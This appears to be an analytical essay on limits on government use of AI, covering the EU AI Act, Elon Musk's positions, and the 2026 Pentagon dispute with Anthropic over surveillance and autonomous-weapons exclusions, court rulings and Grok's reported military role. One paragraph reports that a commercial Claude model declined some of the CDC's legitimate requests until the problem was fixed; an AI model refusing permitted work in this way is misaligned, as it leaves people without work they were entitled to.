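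An unlawful licensing scheme can survive even while the Constitution remains in force, because a court can strike it down only if someone sues. A developer whose next release depends on the goodwill of the officials who run the scheme has a strong reason not to. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials are acting out of caution or revenge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes one contributor's suspicion that officials were not very frightened of Anthropic's models and wanted to punish the company for its stance on military use. Published criteria would have made that suspicion much easier to check.

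The government may have had good reasons to intervene, since a model that is very good at hacking could do serious damage. Anthropic itself accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, and people who mainly fear AI would want them to do so. These people would have more reason to trust that power if Congress had defined it and companies could appeal against its use.

### "Default legal" for whom?

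In 2026 the United States has not done very well at limiting government to protect either citizens or companies. Musk's clearest recent statement on such limits was about companies. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina at the start of September, Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios asked Musk what governments should and shouldn't do. Musk replied that "new things must be default legal as opposed to default illegal", according to Axios, and complained that Europe slows technology down by doing the opposite.

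At the British summit in 2023, Musk still thought that "having a referee is a good thing" (Fortune, 2023). The published accounts of his G20 remarks mention no limits on what police or armies may do with AI, although he was speaking to ministers from countries that buy the technology. The American government also argued for light regulation at the meeting, and Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) points out that this largely suits the biggest AI companies.

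Musk's two positions are consistent if "default legal" applies only to private people and firms. They could then do anything the law does not forbid, while officials could do only what the law permits. The Constitution is supposed to work roughly this way, since it gives the federal government a list of powers. But agencies that buy location data because nobody has forbidden it already treat new technology as default legal for themselves.

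Giving governments less power over companies would sometimes protect the public. The James Madison Institute argues that a government that can delay an AI release can extract concessions from the developer, and that these could start out sensible and end in restrictions on speech. Similarly, Google needed nobody's permission to move location records off its servers, and a law requiring it to keep them there would have left them within reach of the police.

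In other cases, leaving companies alone would make suppression easier. Agencies would have no location histories to buy if brokers could not lawfully assemble them, but this would require regulating brokers. Inspectors would need access to a developer's work to look for hidden loyalties in a model. Musk accepted duties of this general kind for developers when he backed SB 1047. Models that anyone can download are also harder to keep from agencies, which can run them on their own computers without a supplier being able to refuse. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate these models.

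A warrant requirement for data that government agencies buy would avoid this conflict, because it would bind only the agencies and would not delay any model or robot. Anyone who wanted new technology to be legal for inventors but also feared the state could support it. Musk did not ask for it in February or, as far as the published accounts show, at the G20.

### What the European Union forbids

Europe regulates AI companies more heavily than the United States does, and it has also set clearer limits on officials. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned several uses of AI that governments might want. Officials may not score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in unrelated matters. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or camera footage, or use faces to infer a person's politics or religion. Police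 may not use someone's personality or profile alone to predict that they will commit a crime.

The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims, prevent an attack or locate suspects in serious crimes. Even then they need approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they may start first and request approval within 24 hours. These rules would prohibit Moscow's practice of stopping known activists in the metro. The Act sets conditions on searching recorded footage afterwards, as Iran's authorities reportedly did, but does not ban it.

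The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments that suppress dissent usually call it a threat to national security, so the exemption covers much of what Musk was worried about. The EU's highest court has held in other cases that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. This may narrow the exemption, but nobody yet knows how those rulings would apply to the Act.

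Hungary showed how a member state might test the rules. In March 2025, its parliament banned Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Critics said this broke the AI Act. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not act against participants. The marchers' numbers probably protected them more than the Act did, just as numbers protected unveiled women in Iran.

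### A government that could ignore its constitution

All these limits depend on officials obeying judges. Courts have no troops, and the marshals who enforce federal court orders in the United States work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. A president who defies the Supreme Court today has to worry that generals, officials and police will side with the judges. If machines that obeyed the president did the work of all these people, courts would have no way to enforce a ruling against the president.

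This objection is correct about a government that already has such machines. It is less convincing about one still trying to get them, because that government needs money from Congress, data, contracts and a large staff, all of which law can still regulate. Some legal scholars have proposed that AI working for the state should have to refuse clearly illegal orders, as soldiers must. A robot built this way would not arrest members of Congress just because a president told it to. But a president who controlled the robot's training could remove this restriction, so Congress would have to let people outside the executive branch inspect the system, and stop funding it if they found a change.

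Inspectors would need to be in place before the machines, but American courts are slow. If someone sued over data that an agency bought today, and the case took as long as Carpenter's and Chatrie's, the Supreme Court would rule in 2033. Musk thinks AI might surpass all human intelligence before then. Congress could act sooner, because it does not have to wait for a case.

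## The Pentagon contracts of 2026 as a test of whether companies restrain governments

Until Congress acts, a supplier's contract may be the only thing that stops an agency from using AI in ways the law does not yet address. Patel asked Musk whether AI companies should set such limits on governments. Less than three weeks after the interview came out, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop the last two limits in its terms or face punishment.

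### The two exclusions Anthropic kept

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Until early 2026 it was the only frontier model on the military's classified networks, where it was available through Palantir. The other three companies' models ran on unclassified networks, and all three companies had agreed to lift the safeguards that apply to ordinary users, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

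Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either exclusion, as Judge Rita Lin explained in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it, and because it could not read the Pentagon's prompts, it might never find out if officials broke the agreement.

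A refusal trained into the model can stop a user directly, which a contract clause can't do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nobody had meant to obstruct the agency. Patel had asked Musk whether Grok should be able to refuse requests.

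In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the same two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

Amodei gave a different reason for each exclusion. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". More reliable models might therefore remove his objection to the weapons, but his main objection to surveillance would remain until the law changed.

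### xAI accepts and Anthropic refuses

By mid-February, one of the other three companies had told the Pentagon it would accept "all lawful use" at any level of classification. A source told Axios that the company was xAI (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*). On 23 February, news broke that xAI had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems on those terms, which a defence official confirmed to Axios (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*).

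Hegseth met Amodei the next day. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because a company that endangers national security would not also be essential to it.

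Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The following afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced the label and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

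That last order went much further than cancelling a contract. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. The company told the court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least twenty times as much. A supplier that refuses a government's terms normally expects to lose that government's business, but Anthropic also stood to lose customers that sold other products or services to the government.

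### What the other companies agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the night of 27 February. The agreement permitted "all lawful purposes", and its limit on autonomous weapons applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". That was too harsh about one part of the deal, because OpenAI said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and cleared engineers involved, which could give it more practical influence than Anthropic's contract had.

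After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause to their contract in early March that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. The law mostly lets agencies buy such data, so the clause went beyond a promise to obey the law, though "intentional" leaves some room for argument. The Pentagon accepted it within days of punishing Anthropic for wanting a limit on surveillance.

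Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. According to press accounts, the contract allows use for any lawful government purpose. It also states that the AI is not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. More than 600 Google employees had asked the company not to supply AI for classified work.

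| Company | Terms for classified work | Limits beyond existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused "all lawful use" | Would have excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons |
| xAI | All lawful use | None reported |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with bought data |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | A statement of what the AI is not intended for, with no veto |

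xAI also went further than its rivals on weapons. In January the Pentagon had started a contest, with $100 million in prizes, for software that lets people direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Axios reported that xAI was the only frontier developer to bid in its own right. OpenAI took part in a limited way, offering to turn spoken commands into digital instructions but not to control drones, connect weapons or select targets.

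xAI's bid leaves open whether it would build a fully autonomous weapon, since a drone swarm can fly itself and still wait for a person to approve each attack. But Musk had signed the 2017 letter warning that despots might use autonomous weapons against innocent people, and his company was now competing for work that its main rivals largely avoided.

### Grok and the strikes on Iran

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Most of what the public knows about Grok's part in it comes from a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI over gas turbines that power one of its data centres near Memphis. On 15 June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case because the data centre supported military operations. It attached a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

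News reports differ on what Stanley credited when he wrote about an attack on 2,000 targets with over 2,000 munitions within 96 hours. According to *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP story in Terra Daily, he credited Maven, the targeting system that Palantir supplies. According to Fields (2026), in *Musk’s Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran*, he credited the chatbot. Stanciuc (2026) also credits Grok, in *Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran*.

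The quotations do not show which system Stanley named first, because each one starts at the word "enabled" and the reporter supplied the words before it. Stanley then praised "the greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model", so he linked Grok to the strikes in some way, even if he named another system first.

The dates suggest that the military relied more on Maven than on Grok to choose targets in the first four days of the war. Grok might have had some small role, but it is very unlikely to have become central by then. American forces hit about 2,000 targets in those four days, the last of which, 4 March, came only nine days after xAI's agreement was reported. Defence officials had just told Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and in March the government acknowledged that it was still using Claude in the war. On 8 June, Tech Times' *The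 Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) described the Pentagon as still testing models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements.

Stanley's statement is better evidence about June. He swore that Grok was already in use within Maven. He also named it one of only four models supporting critical work on Secret and Top Secret networks, according to The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines*. He had a reason to make Grok sound important, since the government was arguing that the data centre's power should stay on. But officials kept praising it. In September, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that military users of Maven had found Grok "way faster" than Claude or ChatGPT, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

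Patel had warned Musk that he was becoming a contractor the government could not do without. Four months later, the government argued in court that a pollution case against Musk's company threatened national security. Anthropic's rivals could see that the government had punished Anthropic, which set limits, and was now defending a supplier that had set none.

### The case against a supplier's veto

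The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers who answer to them should decide how the country fights, and Hegseth contrasted them with "unelected tech executives". A senior official also told Axios that Anthropic's two categories had large grey areas and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier. This is a serious argument for anyone worried about power concentration, because an owner who can decide which wars an army may use its software in has power that voters did not give him.

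Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), offers a more careful version. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks it can't reasonably become embedded in military systems and then reserve "a private veto over lawful operations". Claude had become embedded, and the military needed months to remove it. An army is much worse off discovering a supplier's objection halfway through a war than hearing it before signing the contract.

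Anthropic had included the exclusions from the start, and the Pentagon had accepted them when it gave the company a top secret clearance and a contract. Lin found no evidence for Michael's accusation that Anthropic had asked to approve operations. Michael based it on a meeting in December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him that officials could call the company for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic could see that as flexibility, while Michael saw it as having to ask permission during an emergency. His worry is reasonable for missile defence, where nobody has time to make a call, but much less so for mass domestic surveillance, which takes months to set up.

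Elections are also a poor check on secret programmes, since voters can't object to what they don't know about, and a government might use surveillance against the people who want to vote it out. The argument shows that a supplier shouldn't run a war, but not that every supplier must sell whatever the government wants. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

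### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The first, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. In California, Anthropic challenged the label applied under this law, along with Trump's order and the ban on contractors. The second, from 2018, concerns the security of government purchasing, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges to decisions under it.

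Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a chance to respond first. Government lawyers had largely dropped the argument that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door. They conceded that the model was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands, and argued instead that the government could not trust the company.

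An email from Michael to Amodei also damaged that claim. On 2 March, Michael had written the memo calling Anthropic a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal label, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still buy AI from anyone it liked.

The D.C. Circuit was far more willing to defer to Hegseth. In April it declined to suspend the second label, weighing a contained financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of military technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals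 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges had suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability might be enough to justify the label. But Grok and ChatGPT are unpredictable too, so unpredictability alone can't explain why the Pentagon labelled only Anthropic.

The rulings overlap less than the headlines suggested. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Under Lin's ruling, it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for unrelated business, and the agencies she named cannot enforce Trump's order. The courts still seem to disagree about whether the government was retaliating, and a higher court may have to resolve that.

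On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). It was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

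By then the Pentagon had largely replaced Claude. Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude, that Maven had switched "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of that month. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that staff had also gained access to Grok and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again.

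### Whether Musk contradicted himself

Musk's warning that government might use AI to suppress the population and the report that his company would let the American military use Grok for anything lawful came less than three weeks apart. To suppress a population, a government would need to watch everybody and use force without relying on people who might refuse. The two uses Anthropic excluded are close to these, and Musk's company gave up any contractual right to object to either. It also made it harder for other companies to refuse, because Hegseth could point to vendors who had raised no concerns.

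The other reading starts from Musk's own remedy, limited government, and holds that a supplier should obey the law and leave it to legislators and judges to restrain the state. This approach also limits the owner's power, which Musk's critics tend to overlook. If xAI had kept a veto, Musk personally would have had a say over which military operations could use Grok, and people who fear powerful owners would have had good reason to object.

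This second reading makes the contract defensible, but it fits badly with Musk's belief that corporations are more moral than government. That belief is a reason for a supplier to keep some say in how its product is used. And if the law is the only restraint, gaps in the law become urgent, since "lawful" use includes building files on Americans from bought data.

The treatment of Anthropic is a better test of Musk's principle than xAI's agreement to the Pentagon's terms. A believer in limited government could accept those terms and still insist that a rival be free to decline them without punishment. Many people who distrust the state took that position. The libertarian Cato Institute filed a brief on Anthropic's side, and Patel joined another, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 27 February, the day of Trump's order, Musk wrote on X that "Anthropic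 hates Western Civilization". Earlier that month he had praised the company's work on tracing deception inside models.

One post is weak evidence of what Musk thinks about the label, and he may have been expressing his old dislike of AI he considers "woke". Commercial interest would also explain xAI's choice, since the dispute opened classified networks to Grok months before SpaceX sold shares to the public. But signing was compatible with his stated view of law. Attacking a company on the day a president ordered the whole government to drop it is much harder to reconcile with a fear of what governments do to people who resist them.

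### How far one refusal can go

The outcome supports Musk's claim that states are stronger than companies. In 2017 he predicted that governments would obtain AI "at gunpoint, if necessary". The president later threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences, and a cabinet secretary talked of forcing it to hand over its product. The government did not carry out either threat, and did not need to, because other companies were willing to sell.

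Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of some uses, but the Pentagon still had a capable model for them. Similarly, in 2018 Google gave up its work on Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage, after its engineers revolted. The project continued with other suppliers and grew into the system that helped strike Iran. Michael has since concluded that relying on one model was a mistake and that the Pentagon should always have several, which will leave the next company that refuses with even less leverage.

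Anthropic's refusal did have some effect. Without the public quarrel, OpenAI would have had much less reason to seek a ban on surveillance using purchased data, and the Pentagon would have had less reason to grant it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and companies can't entirely ignore their engineers when engineers are scarce. Anthropic also survived. Its valuation rose, a court protected it within three weeks, and by April officials were discussing how to use its newest model to defend government computers.

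A poorer company with a less valuable product might have given in by the deadline. If all four developers had insisted on the same two exclusions, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse, because its alternatives would have been weaker models or a legal fight over the Defense Production Act. xAI's agreement removed that possibility before Hegseth and Amodei met.
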